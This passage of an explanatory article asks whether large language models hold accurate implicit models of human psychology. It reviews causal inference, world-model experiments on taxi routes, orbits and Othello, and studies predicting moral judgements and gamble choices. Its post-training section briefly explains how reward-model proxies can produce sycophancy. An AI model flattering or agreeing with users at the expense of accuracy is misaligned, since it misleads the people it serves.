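# Whether large language models have accurate implicit models of human psychology

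## What it means to have a model of human psychology

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large amounts of text. They can often predict how a person will answer a question or choose between two options, and they can also change people's minds. Researchers disagree about whether this success comes from an accurate model of how human minds work or from statistical patterns that track what people say without capturing why they say it. Part of the disagreement is about words, because "having a model of people" can mean several things.

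Suppose Maria has told a chatbot that she is a nurse, takes the train to work and has two small children. A researcher asks the chatbot whether Maria would support a higher tax on petrol, and it answers yes. The researcher then asks Maria, who also says yes, so the chatbot has made one correct prediction.

On its own this shows very little, because the chatbot could have reached the same answer in several ways. If 60% of people in Maria's country support the tax, a program that answers yes for everybody is right 60% of the time. The chatbot may have improved on that by learning from text that people who write about their train commute tend to write favourably about petrol taxes. Or it may have inferred that the tax would cost Maria almost nothing and that she worries about the air her children breathe.

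The two programs make different predictions when circumstances change. Suppose Maria's brother drives to work and opposes the tax. His car breaks down, and he takes the train for a week. A program that relies on the commuting pattern now rates him as more likely to support the tax, while a program that keeps track of what the tax costs him doesn't change its forecast, because he will be driving again on Monday.

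### How language models are trained

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first and largest stage of training, developers feed it text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to whichever token comes next. A *base model* is a language model that has had only this training. It continues text and has no habit of answering questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model from Meta continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and produce what look like fragments of web pages. A model with further training names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

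That further training is *post-training*, which turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Developers train the model on example questions with good answers, on human preferences, and on problems, such as those in mathematics, where a program can check the result. Training on preferences usually requires a second model, the *reward model*. People pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score answers to fit their choices. In the standard version, if answers A and B score r(A) and r(B), the probability that people prefer A is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher.

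Lambert calls this score "at best a proxy objective", because it stands in for what the developers wanted and can differ from it. If the people comparing answers like hearing that they are right, agreeable answers will score higher. The assistant may then develop *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

A program that has to predict the next word of an advice column or a forum quarrel will do better if it can to some extent predict how people react, even though no stage of this training is designed to teach psychology. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025) contrasts this with older computer simulations of social behaviour, in which researchers had to program the rules explicitly. Those rules were crude, but anyone could read them. A language model's *implicit model of people* is whatever inside it makes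 it predict certain human responses rather than others, without anyone having programmed it in.

This definition is deliberately weak, since a built-in habit of guessing yes would meet it, and the stronger claims need stronger terms. A *mechanism* is the set of internal parts and steps that produce a behaviour. A *world model* is an internal representation of a domain's possible states and the rules by which they change, which the system uses to predict. Researchers disagree about whether a system that predicts well must have one. A *causal model* can be used to predict what would happen if something were changed, which requires more than knowing what tends to occur together.

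### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The standard way to make that last definition precise comes from a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. Judea Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, sorts questions into three levels:

- *Association* concerns what one observation suggests about another. Customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, and a shop can read this straight off its sales records. Pearl writes it P(y|x), the probability of y given that we see x.
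- *Intervention* concerns what happens if somebody acts. If the shop doubles the price of toothpaste, its old records may mislead it, because earlier price rises came about under other market conditions. The notation is P(y|do(x)), the probability of y given that we make x happen.
- *Counterfactual* questions look back at a particular case and ask how it would have gone otherwise. My headache went away after I took an aspirin; would it have gone away without one?

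Information from a lower level does not generally answer a question from a higher one. The answers at different levels can differ widely, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a charity sends 200 messages asking for a donation, each to a different reader. Half are relevant, meaning they mention something the reader cares about, and 50% of these persuade the reader to donate. Only 10% of the irrelevant messages do. Length has no effect on whether a message persuades anyone, but the charity's writers write more when they have something relevant to say, so 80 of the relevant messages are long, compared with 20 of the irrelevant ones.

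| | Long messages | Short messages |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 80 sent, 40 persuade | 20 sent, 10 persuade |
| Irrelevant | 20 sent, 2 persuade | 80 sent, 8 persuade |
| All | 100 sent, 42 persuade | 100 sent, 18 persuade |

Within each kind of message, length makes no difference: the rate is 50% in both cells of the top row and 10% in both cells of the row below. But length seems to matter a great deal in the totals, where long messages persuade 42% of the time and short ones 18%. A program given only message length would find 42 of the 60 persuaded readers (70%) by predicting that every long message persuades, and it would keep doing well as long as the same writers kept their habits. Length here is a *proxy feature*, meaning that it correlates with the outcome in the data without causing it.

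After looking at the bottom row, the charity tells its writers to make every message long, so they pad the 100 short ones. Padding doesn't make a message more relevant, so the 100 relevant messages still persuade 50 readers and the 100 irrelevant ones still persuade 10. The total is still 60 out of 200, or 30%, rather than the 84 predicted by applying the bottom row's 42% to all 200 messages.

In Pearl's notation, P(persuaded | long) is 0.42 and P(persuaded | do(long)) is 0.30. Both are averages of the same two persuasion rates, 50% for relevant long messages and 10% for irrelevant ones, but with different weights. Among messages that were already long, 80% are relevant, which gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. When the charity makes every message long, 50% are relevant, as in the whole batch, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30. When a third factor Z affects both X and Y, Pearl's general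 formula is P(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|x,z) P(z), summed over the values of Z. It holds only if nothing else affects both X and Y. Somebody has to know or assume this from an understanding of how people write and read messages, because it can't be determined from the table.

The counterfactual level requires still more. Suppose a reader received an irrelevant message and gave nothing, and we want to know whether a relevant message would have persuaded her. Even if the charity runs a perfect experiment, assigning relevance at random, and finds the same rates of giving (50% for relevant messages and 10% for irrelevant ones), the
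 answer is uncertain. Of every 100 readers, 90 would not give after an irrelevant message. If the other 10 would also give after a relevant message, then 40 of the 90 would have given to a relevant appeal, and her chance is 44%. If none of the 10 would, which is implausible but consistent with the figures, then 50 of the 90 would have given, and her chance is 56%. The experiment fits both cases equally well, so narrowing the range requires some account of what goes on in individual readers.

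In an interview a few months after the release of GPT-4, Judea Pearl said that language models are not restricted to learning associations, because text can itself contain information about interventions and counterfactuals (Dana Mackenzie, 2023, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*). He had previously held something close to the opposite view. For example, a model trained on a fundraiser's report that padding the messages changed nothing can give the right answer about padding. Pearl added that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own, because after it had worked through one problem, a user would have to prompt it from scratch on another with the same causal structure. This was one expert's judgement of the systems of 2023, made in conversation, and it does not settle much about later ones. Pearl does, however, identify a real difference between reproducing what somebody else found by experiment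 and working out the effect of an action that nobody has written about.

### Five readings of the question

Someone who asks whether a language model has an accurate model of human psychology may be asking about its predictions of answers, its mechanism, its predictions of effects, its reasoning about mental states, or its internal representations. A language model can do well on any one of these and badly on another.

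**Predicting answers.** This is the easiest to check, since it only requires comparing the system's responses with real ones. The usual term is *statistical realism*. Li and Ji's *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) defines it as the degree to which simulated responses reproduce properties of observed human responses, such as averages, distributions or differences between groups. The program that had access only to the length of the charity's messages does fairly well on this measure.

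**Sharing the mechanism.** On this reading, a system has a model of human psychology only if it reaches its answers the way people do. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, compare this to multiplication. A program that looks up every product in a stored table gives the same answers as a person who works them out, but it has not learned the person's method. People sometimes use lookup tables too, which is one reason this reading is hard to test. Hu, Sosa and Ullman also discuss the mirror test, which an animal or a child with a red dot on its forehead passes by touching its own forehead when it sees its reflection. They imagine an engineer who programs a robot to pass by raising its arm to its forehead whenever it senses a red dot. The robot passes, but this is not evidence that it recognises itself.

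Sharing someone's mental mechanisms is also not enough to predict their answers. Maria and her brother presumably have nearly all the same mechanisms, but he may still be very bad at guessing her answers because he does not know what she has read or what she worries about.

**Predicting effects.** A *treatment effect* is the difference an intervention makes to a response. Suppose support for the petrol tax averages 60 on a 100-point scale among people who have read nothing about it, and 64 among people who have read a message about air quality. A simulator that predicts 62 for both groups misses this four-point effect, even though each prediction is only two points off. Another simulator predicts 40 and 44, which gives the right effect although both predictions are 20 points too low. Li and Ji therefore treat responses and effects as "distinct estimation targets".

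Predicting effects also doesn't require the human mechanism. A charity with records of a thousand randomised trials could look up how well each of its old messages works without knowing why. It would struggle to predict the effect of a message unlike any of the old ones.

**Coherent theory of mind.** *Theory of mind* is the ability to understand behaviour as the product of beliefs, desires and other mental states. In a classic test, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves, someone moves it to a box while she is away, and the test-taker predicts where she will look for it. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" gives the right answer, the basket, without attributing any belief to Sally. They call prediction from such cues *associative* theory of mind,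 and reasoning from mental states as causes *causal* theory of mind. If a friend phones Sally and tells her about the move, someone using the rule will still predict that she looks in the basket, while someone reasoning from what she now believes will predict the box.

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) defines a theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour, which should be coherent, abstract and consistent. A coherent model applies the same principles systematically. An abstract model works for choosing a film as well as for choosing a piece of fruit. If a consistent model infers from Maria's "yes" that she cares about clean air, it should also predict a "yes" from someone who cares about clean air.

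None of this makes the theory true. A system could consistently apply the false theory that people care only about money, and so predict that Maria will leave nursing as soon as another job pays more. A system that shared the human mechanism might not have a theory at all, since people may not always use one. Hu and colleagues mention rival accounts in which people put themselves in the other person's place, or read mental states fairly directly from what they can see.

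A more demanding version is *planning theory of mind*, which means using a causal theory of mind during an interaction to plan how to change someone's beliefs or choices. To win over Maria's brother, a good persuader might first ask what bothers him about the tax, learn that it is his fuel bill, and only then bring up the rebate for drivers. A system could answer every question about Sally correctly and still fail to ask the brother about his objections before trying to persuade him.

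**Internal representation.** Finally, a network's internal activity might encode people's mental states, whatever its answers look like. Lin describes the two main ways to test this. In *probing*, researchers train a small separate classifier to predict some property, such as whether a character's belief is false, from that activity. In a *causal intervention*, they alter the activity and check whether the output changes.

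The second tool, altering the network's activity, matters because a network could carry information without using it. For example, its activity might differ reliably between stories in which Sally knows about the move and stories in which she does not, while its answers come entirely from the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. A probe would detect the difference, but the network would still answer that Sally will look in the basket, even after she learns of the move by phone. If altering the activity changes the answer, the representation is at least part of what produces that answer, though it could represent something other than Sally's knowledge, such as how often the story mentions the basket.

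## The argument that language models lack a coherent world model

Critics who doubt that language models understand people usually start from a more general doubt, about whether these systems have a coherent model of anything. Their argument has four steps:

1. A system can predict a domain accurately without having recovered the rules that govern it.
2. Training rewards a language model only for its outputs, so a model that predicts well without the rules scores as highly as one that has them.
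3. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't show that a language model has recovered the rules.
4. If it hasn't, it should fail when conditions differ from those in its training data.

The usual example of the first step comes from astronomy. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, and could predict their positions almost perfectly. His geometry didn't explain why orbits have this shape, and it was no use for any other problem. Kepler's ellipses follow from Isaac Newton's laws of motion and gravity, which also apply to tides and falling stones.

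In *Statistics versus Understanding*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, gives the more everyday example of watch advertisements, which show 10:10 more often than any other time. A program that has learned this frequency, but nothing about what the hands mean, will tend to draw 10:10 whatever time a user asks for. Marcus writes that in such cases "the statistics outweigh understanding". In *Communications of the ACM*, he similarly blames models' invented facts on a technology "built on autocompletion, not factuality".

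David Manheim, who writes about the risks of AI, makes a more moderate version of the argument in *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World*. He grants that a language model must contain information about the world. GPT-2, an early model, gives Darwin as the author of *On the Origin of Species* with a probability of 83.4%, so its internal numbers must somehow encode the connection. But Manheim thinks language models lack coherence. A coherent reasoner answers every question from one consistent picture of the world and can tell which part applies. He compares two students in a physics exam who are given an object's mass, volume, temperature, velocity and position, and have to work out how much energy it will transfer to the ground. One recognises a problem about falling bodies and ignores the temperature, while the other looks for a formula that contains some of the given quantities.

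Manheim argues that a language model holds many partial models of the world and switches between them according to the wording of the conversation. For example, it may invent a reference to a journal article because that kind of text would have a reference at that point. One reader objected that models might instead invent facts because the people who compare answers during post-training may prefer an attempted answer over "I don't know". In a reply, someone who appears to be Manheim concedes that the theory doesn't explain everything, but restates the claim that the models of the world inside a language model are together "a bunch of fragments".

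In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, neural network pioneer Yann LeCun proposes a system with a world model as a separate component, rather than relying on one to emerge from prediction. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) cite the paper in *General agents contain world models* as an example of an explicitly model-based design, but argue that capable systems end up with a world model anyway.

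### Two tests on taxi routes

To test the argument, researchers need a domain whose rules they know completely. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used the streets of Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. The researchers computed routes between the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides, and wrote each route as a sequence of origin, destination, compass directions, and an end marker. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next item in these sequences, without giving them a map.

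The researchers trained models on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths with street lengths randomly changed to imitate traffic, and random walks. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and the model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of points.

Vafa and colleagues argue that legal next moves are weak evidence, and they show why with a game. Two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Two positions can differ greatly and still allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, so a proper test has to look at longer continuations. The researchers devised two:

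- *Compression* checks whether a model treats histories that lead to the same state alike. If two routes reach the same intersection and the rides have the same destination, exactly the same continuations are legal after both. The model fails if it accepts a continuation after one route and rejects it after the other.
- *Distinction* checks whether a model keeps different states apart. From two different intersections, some sequence of turns is legal at one and impossible at the other. *Recall* is the share of these telling sequences that the model also accepts at the first intersection and rejects at the second. *Precision* is the share of the differences drawn by the model that are real.

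In both tests a model "accepts" a sequence if it gives every step a probability above 1%.

Vafa and colleagues also tested the models with detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with the legal turn it had ranked lowest, always leaving a route to the destination.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (precision / recall) | Valid rides, no detours | Valid rides, 1% detours | Valid rides, 75% detours |
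|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 99% | 66% | 0% |
| Shortest paths, altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 96% | 64% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 51% |

A perfect map would score 1.00 and 100% throughout. Sequences in the shortest-path training set average about 40 items, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would affect only about a third of rides. The drop from 99% to 66% means that about a third of rides failed, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to make the model fail.

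The researchers also drew the map that each model's routes implied. They started from the real intersections and added a false street only when they could not explain a route without one. Even the map from the best model, which was trained on random walks, had many streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. To check whether a few errors on a correct map could have caused this, they inserted random errors at the same rate into routes from the true map. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan.

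General-purpose language models did badly on the same kind of test. Vafa and colleagues gave eight of them puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole seating plan. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored 0.21 on compression. The other seven scored between 0.08 and 0.53. Developers have since replaced all eight, so these scores do not describe current systems.

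### Orbits without gravity

A year later, Vafa, Chang and colleagues gave a transformer Kepler's problem in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). Any small set of examples fits many different rules, so they examined which rule the transformer used to extend the examples. That rule reveals a system's *inductive bias*, the kind of pattern it tends to assume. A system that has learned Newtonian mechanics should extend new examples according to Newton's laws.

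The researchers trained the network on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further on a small number of gravitational forces and had it predict the rest, which it did poorly. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A simple program given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law from the same examples in all five samples.

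Vafa and colleagues cite work by Lemos and colleagues (2023), who recovered the law of gravity from similar orbit data using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. The data therefore contained enough information for a system that already assumed part of the answer. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the plain transformer missed gravity, a question the 2025 experiment left open.

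Vafa and colleagues also tested three commercial reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received a planet's full path and ten of its 450 force values and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training text, so the test suggests that a model can have a law available and still not apply it unprompted. However, the test covered only five solar systems, and the prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces.

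### Evidence from inside the networks

All of these tests evaluate a network by its outputs. Other researchers have looked at networks' internal activity, and some of their findings contradict the critics.

The best-known case is a network trained on Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by enclosing them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares such as C5 or D6, and the network received no rules and no picture of a board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The researchers also tried removing from training every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. The error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%, so memory can't explain the network's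 accuracy.

They then trained probes to predict from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when they applied the same method to an untrained network. The network also uses this information to predict moves. When they altered its activity so that the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, its predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board.

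Li and colleagues needed a fairly complex probe, so a sceptic could suspect that the probe computed part of the board state itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg answered part of this worry in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) by showing that a much simpler probe succeeds if it looks for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard extended the work to seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them recover the board layout.

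A network can nevertheless represent a board and make little use of it on other tasks. Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained Othello networks further on new tasks and found that they tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. When one network had to reconstruct whole boards, it often got discs wrong, but its boards still allowed the correct legal moves. It had recovered as much of the board as its original task required. Othello training still helped with the new task of judging which colour had more discs, where a transformer with that training was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for one without it.

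The taxi result has also been challenged directly. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the network trained on random walks, whose tangled map had become the symbol of the critique. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the network's activity at least 90% of the time. To check that the network used this information, they edited its activity to change the taxi's represented position from one intersection to another next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the correct turn for the new position, which it never did without the edit.

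Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to the network losing track of its position. The network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns in a small part of its activity. When the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can take over, and the network picks a turn that is legal there. This happens mostly on rides that have already gone on for long and are still far from their destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of the test behind the tangled map. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, had already adjusted the original test so that it didn't require longer-range planning than the training routes. Without that adjustment, a planning failure could be mistaken for a faulty map.

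When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, only about a third of the way to a perfect score. So the network had a good map but used it unreliably. This weakens the argument that bad outputs imply a missing model, at least for this network.

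The critique holds up much better for the networks trained on shortest paths. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections in them, and these networks almost always failed when detours were frequent. The pattern is similar for Othello. In the 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues, the network trained on random games did well on compression and distinction, while one trained on championship games did poorly. The random data sets were also larger, but size probably does not explain the whole difference, since training the second shortest-path model on ten times as many routes did not help.

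Random walks include streets that a sensible driver would avoid, so they reveal more of the map. Human text is closer to the championship games, because people mostly write and act for reasons. But it also contains mistakes, experiments and explanations, which a list of efficient taxi routes does not.

### What the theorems require

Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind, however, show that a system that performs well enough over a wide enough range of conditions must have learned a model of its domain.

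Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that if a system's decisions achieve close to the best possible results across a large set of interventions (changes to the conditions it faces), one could reconstruct an approximate causal model from those decisions alone. If the system always achieves the best possible results, the reconstruction is exact.

The proof uses the points at which decisions switch. For example, a doctor might have to label patients as high or low risk. "High" is the better label by 3 points of benefit for patients who had treatment X, and "low" is better by 1 point for those who had treatment Y. The doctor knows only that a patient had X with probability p and Y otherwise. A perfect doctor switches to "high" once 3p exceeds 1 − p, which happens at p = 25%. An observer who sees the switch at 25% can infer the 3-to-1 ratio, and can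 infer the causal relations from enough decisions of this kind.

The theorem assumes that the system learns which change has occurred, that its decision doesn't affect the outcome it is judged on, and that the best decision depends on the state of the environment. It also excludes some finely balanced special cases. Predicting text can fit this format. The condition that is harder to meet is low regret under interventions on every relevant variable, which low error on ordinary text doesn't guarantee. Richens and Everitt point out that observations alone generally can't settle whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Pearl noted that text includes reports of experiments, but whether these suffice is an empirical question. The theorem also implies that, under its assumptions, a system without a good causal model must do badly under some change, which supports the critics' fourth step.

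Richens and colleagues prove a related result about agents that pursue goals over several steps. Here a world model means the probability P of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. If an agent can achieve goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is at most a fraction δ below the best possible, its choices determine each P to within

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

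If an event has a 50% probability and the agent always does as well as possible, the error is at most 0.22 with 11-step goals and 0.10 with 51-step goals. In the proof, the agent is given a choice between two goals, and its first action indicates which one is more achievable.

This theorem assumes that the agent can fully observe a finite environment with fixed rules. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to partially observed environments and to agents that act partly at random. But during training, a base model predicts one token at a time in existing text. It doesn't pursue goals, and its predictions don't change what comes next. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that seeks only immediate outcomes need not have a world model. An assistant that carries out long tasks comes closer to meeting the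 theorem's assumptions, though it would still have to succeed across a broad range of goals.

### From street maps to minds

The third step of the critique applies unchanged to people, as the forecast of Maria's answer about the petrol tax showed. The tests are harder to apply to people.

The compression test requires two histories that lead to the same state. Anybody can check that two routes through Manhattan end at the same corner, but there is no similar way to check that two conversations have left a person in the same state of mind, because psychologists have no agreed list of mental states or of the rules by which they change. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a world model to test against. They used Newtonian mechanics for orbits, and psychology has no equivalent. Researchers can test coherence in reasoning about beliefs and desires by writing stories that fix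 what each character knows, but such a story is much simpler than a person.

Human behaviour is also noisy. A turn in Manhattan is either legal or illegal, but Maria could give almost any reply. If only 60% of people who resemble her in every measurable way support the tax, a perfect model's best single guess is still wrong 40% of the time, no better than the program that answers yes for everybody. The compression test would have to compare probabilities instead, and estimating those probabilities requires many people in the same state, which brings back the problem of deciding when two people are in the same state.

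Manheim contrasts language models with humans, who he says have "largely coherent world models". That is more plausible of people's models of falling objects than of their models of other people. Maria's brother might well predict that she would answer differently after two equivalent conversations, and his everyday psychology surely has gaps and contradictions. If he failed the compression test, few people would conclude that he has no model of his sister. Failing the test shows that a language model falls short of an ideal reasoner, but showing that it falls short of people requires a separate comparison.

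The detour test is least affected by these difficulties because it doesn't require knowing anyone's hidden state. Researchers can change the conditions, for example by giving a random half of a group new information, and compare the model's forecast with what people then do. A failure would show that the forecasts are unreliable under that change, but the taxi network is a reason not to conclude more. A language model might represent Maria's beliefs accurately and lose track of them late in a long conversation, or it might never have represented them at all. A wrong forecast of her behavior would look the same in both cases, and only evidence from inside the model could tell them apart.

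## How well models predict what people answer and choose

A model's measured accuracy depends on whether its forecasts are compared with a group's average answer, the spread of answers, or each person's answer. Suppose Maria, her brother and a neighbour rate the petrol tax on a scale from 1 to 7, and give it 6, 2 and 4. A model that predicts 4 for all three gets the average right but misses their disagreement. A model that predicts 2 for Maria, 6 for her brother and 4 for the neighbour gets both the average and the spread right, but swaps the siblings' answers.

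### Moral judgements, before and after rewording

Some of the best evidence that models are accurate comes from predicting average moral judgements. Dillion and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, rate the morality of 464 actions from earlier psychological studies, ranging from yelling at a server to harming another person. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall in perfect step and 0 would mean no such relationship. The correlation held for people of different ages and genders.

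In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues suspected that this success depended on the sentences being familiar to the models. They changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in each of 30 scenarios from the set, so that it looked similar but meant something different. In the United States, 374 people rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1 70B, and Centaur, a version of that Llama model further trained on people's choices in psychology experiments.

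On the original wording, all four models' ratings correlated with people's ratings at between 0.97 and 0.99. On the new wording, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64.

| Change in the scenario | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
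| Setting traps for stray cats → for rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

People's average rating of a scenario moved by 2.20 points when the wording changed. The models' average ratings moved less, by 0.42 points for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for Centaur. The instructions warned that some behaviours would seem bizarre and that this was not an error, so the models should not have treated "shave" as a misprint for "shame".

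Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise according to how similar two texts look rather than what they mean. This conclusion fits the two GPT models better than Llama and Centaur, which responded to many of the changes, though often to different ones than people did.

The original scenarios were also unusually easy. Almost all of people's average ratings lie near +3 or −3. A program that only scored each of the 30 acts as good (+1) or bad (−1) would correlate 0.99 with people's ratings (calculated from the published averages). Most of the reworded scenarios describe acts that are odd or only mildly good or bad, and rating them takes finer judgement, so part of the drop may come from their difficulty rather than their novelty. To separate the two, researchers would need familiar scenarios that people rate near the middle of the scale. None of the four models was a reasoning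 model, and newer systems may detect more of the changes.

### Choices between gambles

Economists have a standard for how people should choose between gambles, so researchers can check whether a model's forecasts follow that standard or people's actual choices. Suppose someone can have $5 for certain or a 60% chance of $10. The *expected value* of the gamble, its average payout over many tries, is 0.6 × $10 = $6. Someone who maximises expected value takes the gamble, but many people would prefer the certain $5. If 55 out of 100 do, a program that predicts everyone will maximise expected value is wrong about those 55.

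People's choices depart from expected value in regular ways, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979. People tend to avoid risk when a gain is likely but seek it when a gain is unlikely, as buyers of lottery tickets do. The pattern reverses for losses, so people will gamble to escape a probable loss and will pay to remove a small chance of one, as buyers of insurance do.

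Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, compared models' forecasts with people's choices in 9,831 such problems, each answered by at least 15 people. The researchers tested five models available in 2024: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o. They asked the models to predict a single participant's choice, to predict the share of participants who would pick each option, or to choose for themselves. Claude 3 Opus did only the first task, because of its cost. In some runs the models answered at once, and in others they first reasoned step by step.

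When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of individual choices correlated 0.94 with maximising expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. The published error figures imply that GPT-4o predicted the lower-value option in only about 3% of problems, while in about a quarter of problems most participants chose it.

GPT-4o's predictions correlated about 0.61 with people's real choices. This figure understates their accuracy, because the researchers compared all-or-nothing predictions with the share of people who chose each option. Even always predicting the more popular option would score below 1. The 0.61 is also not directly comparable with the 0.48, which appears to use the majority's choice rather than the share. But the results were similar when the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the shares, so the question format doesn't explain why it predicted more rational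 choices than people made.

More capable models were generally further from people in this respect. With step-by-step reasoning, the correlation between the models' predictions and expected value was 0.57 for the smaller Llama and 0.80 for the larger one. Answering without this reasoning didn't solve the problem. GPT-4-Turbo's immediate predictions correlated 0.60 with people's choices, but a closer analysis suggested that it sometimes ignored the probabilities altogether. GPT-4o's predictions of how monkeys would choose were less rational and closer to what the human participants had done.

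Liu and colleagues then tested the reverse, inferring what people want from what they choose. Taking a bag with one red sweet over a bag with a blue and a green one is stronger evidence of liking red than taking the red sweet when nothing else is on offer. Jern and colleagues (2017) had asked people to rank 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a preference for a particular item.

Psychologists model this inference by first assuming that people usually choose what they value more. If the available options have total values U₁, U₂ and so on, the probability of choosing option j is

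exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ), summed over all the options.

With two options this is the same curve as in the reward model. *Bayes' rule*, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the inference from a choice to what the options are worth to the person choosing. Suppose the blue and green sweets are worth 1 each, and the red one is equally likely to be worth 2 or 4. Someone chooses the red sweet over getting both of the others. The probability of that choice is 50% if red is worth 2, and 88% if it is worth 4. The chance that red is worth 4 therefore rises from 50% to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.50), or 64%. If the person had chosen red over the blue sweet alone, the chance would have risen to 57%, and if red had been the only option, it would have stayed at 50%.

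People's rankings correlated 0.98 with those predicted by a theory of this kind. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking correlated 0.97 with people's. In a second version, with electric shocks in place of sweets, people followed the theory less closely, and GPT-4o's ranking correlated more strongly with theirs (0.87) than with the theory's (0.74 at best). GPT-4o's ranking therefore reflected something about how people interpret choices that the theory leaves out. The models compared the choices two at a time and in shuffled order, so they were probably not reproducing a published ranking from memory.

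Liu and colleagues conclude that models' predictions match how people expect others to act more closely than how people actually act. This would explain why simulated people can seem convincing. Suppose a chatbot predicts that Maria will choose a 60% chance of $10 over a certain $5. Her brother may find that natural because he expects her to choose the option with the higher average payoff, even though she may take the $5.

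The study did not ask people to predict other people's gambles, so the comparison is indirect. Liu and colleagues cite one supporting study, Faro and Rottenstreich (2006), which found that people predict others will follow expected value more closely than they do themselves. But when people avoided risk themselves, they still predicted that others would avoid it too, only less. Maria's brother might therefore predict her choice better than GPT-4o did, even though he also overestimates how rational she is.

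### Base models and assistants

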